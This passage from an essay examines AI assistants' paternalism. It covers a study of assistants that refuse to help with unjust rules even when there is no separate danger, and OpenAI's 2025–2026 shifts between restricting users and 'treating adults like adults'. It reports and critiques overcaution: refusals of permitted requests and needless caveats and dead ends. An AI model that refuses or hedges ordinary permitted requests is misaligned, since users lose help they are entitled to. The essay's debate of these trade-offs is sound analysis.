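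The study can't test one defence of caution, which is that a real assistant hears only the user's side, and people who break fair rules often think them unfair. In the study's invented cases, the rule really is unjust. Considering everyone who might send the same message might justify some of these refusals. It can hardly justify them all, since the researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once, and many of those cases posed no separate danger.

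A reply that examines the rule and then refuses is better for a user's own judgment than one that treats the rule as beyond question, because it gives the user something to reason with. *Blind Refusal* raises a longer-term worry, though. People have traditionally exchanged advice about bad rules on public forums, where others could read it later. If they now ask a chatbot in private and it declines, that shared store of advice stops growing.

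### Treating adults as adults

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a model other than the one the user had chosen. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Many paying users, especially those attached to GPT-4o, complained that the company was switching models without telling them and treating them like children.

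In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He promised to relax the limits, to "treat adult users like adults", and to allow erotica for verified adults from December. In the Model Spec published later that month, OpenAI still barred erotica in most contexts but said it was exploring a "grown-up mode". OpenAI did not make the promised change in December.

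OpenAI's release notes since then describe both tighter and looser restrictions. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models should refuse to help them with dangerous activities or with hiding harm, and should encourage them to involve a trusted adult. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model many of the protesters had wanted to keep. In March it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer needless caveats and dead ends. These are the company's descriptions of its own changes, and they don't measure how often adults still meet a restriction they find insulting.

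Developers have serious reasons to restrict what their models say. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him. A chatbot can't see that a user is sixteen, or that an adult is in no state to judge what is good for him. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the model to respond with concern and suggest a crisis line instead of telling him where to buy it.

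Most people who write that message may want rope for some ordinary purpose, and a few will be offended. But a brief intervention delays them by only a minute and could save the life of someone in danger. Even Mill allowed this kind of intervention to stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge. Intervening this way respects the user's judgment more than it overrides it, provided that the user gets an answer once the danger has been ruled out.

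The argument is weaker for a calm adult who wants an erotic story or a frank conversation, because the restriction then limits him to protect other people. Separate rules for teenagers are a reasonable way to ease that burden, but they work only if the company can tell who is a teenager. An adult may have to give up some privacy to prove his age before the company lets him decide for himself.
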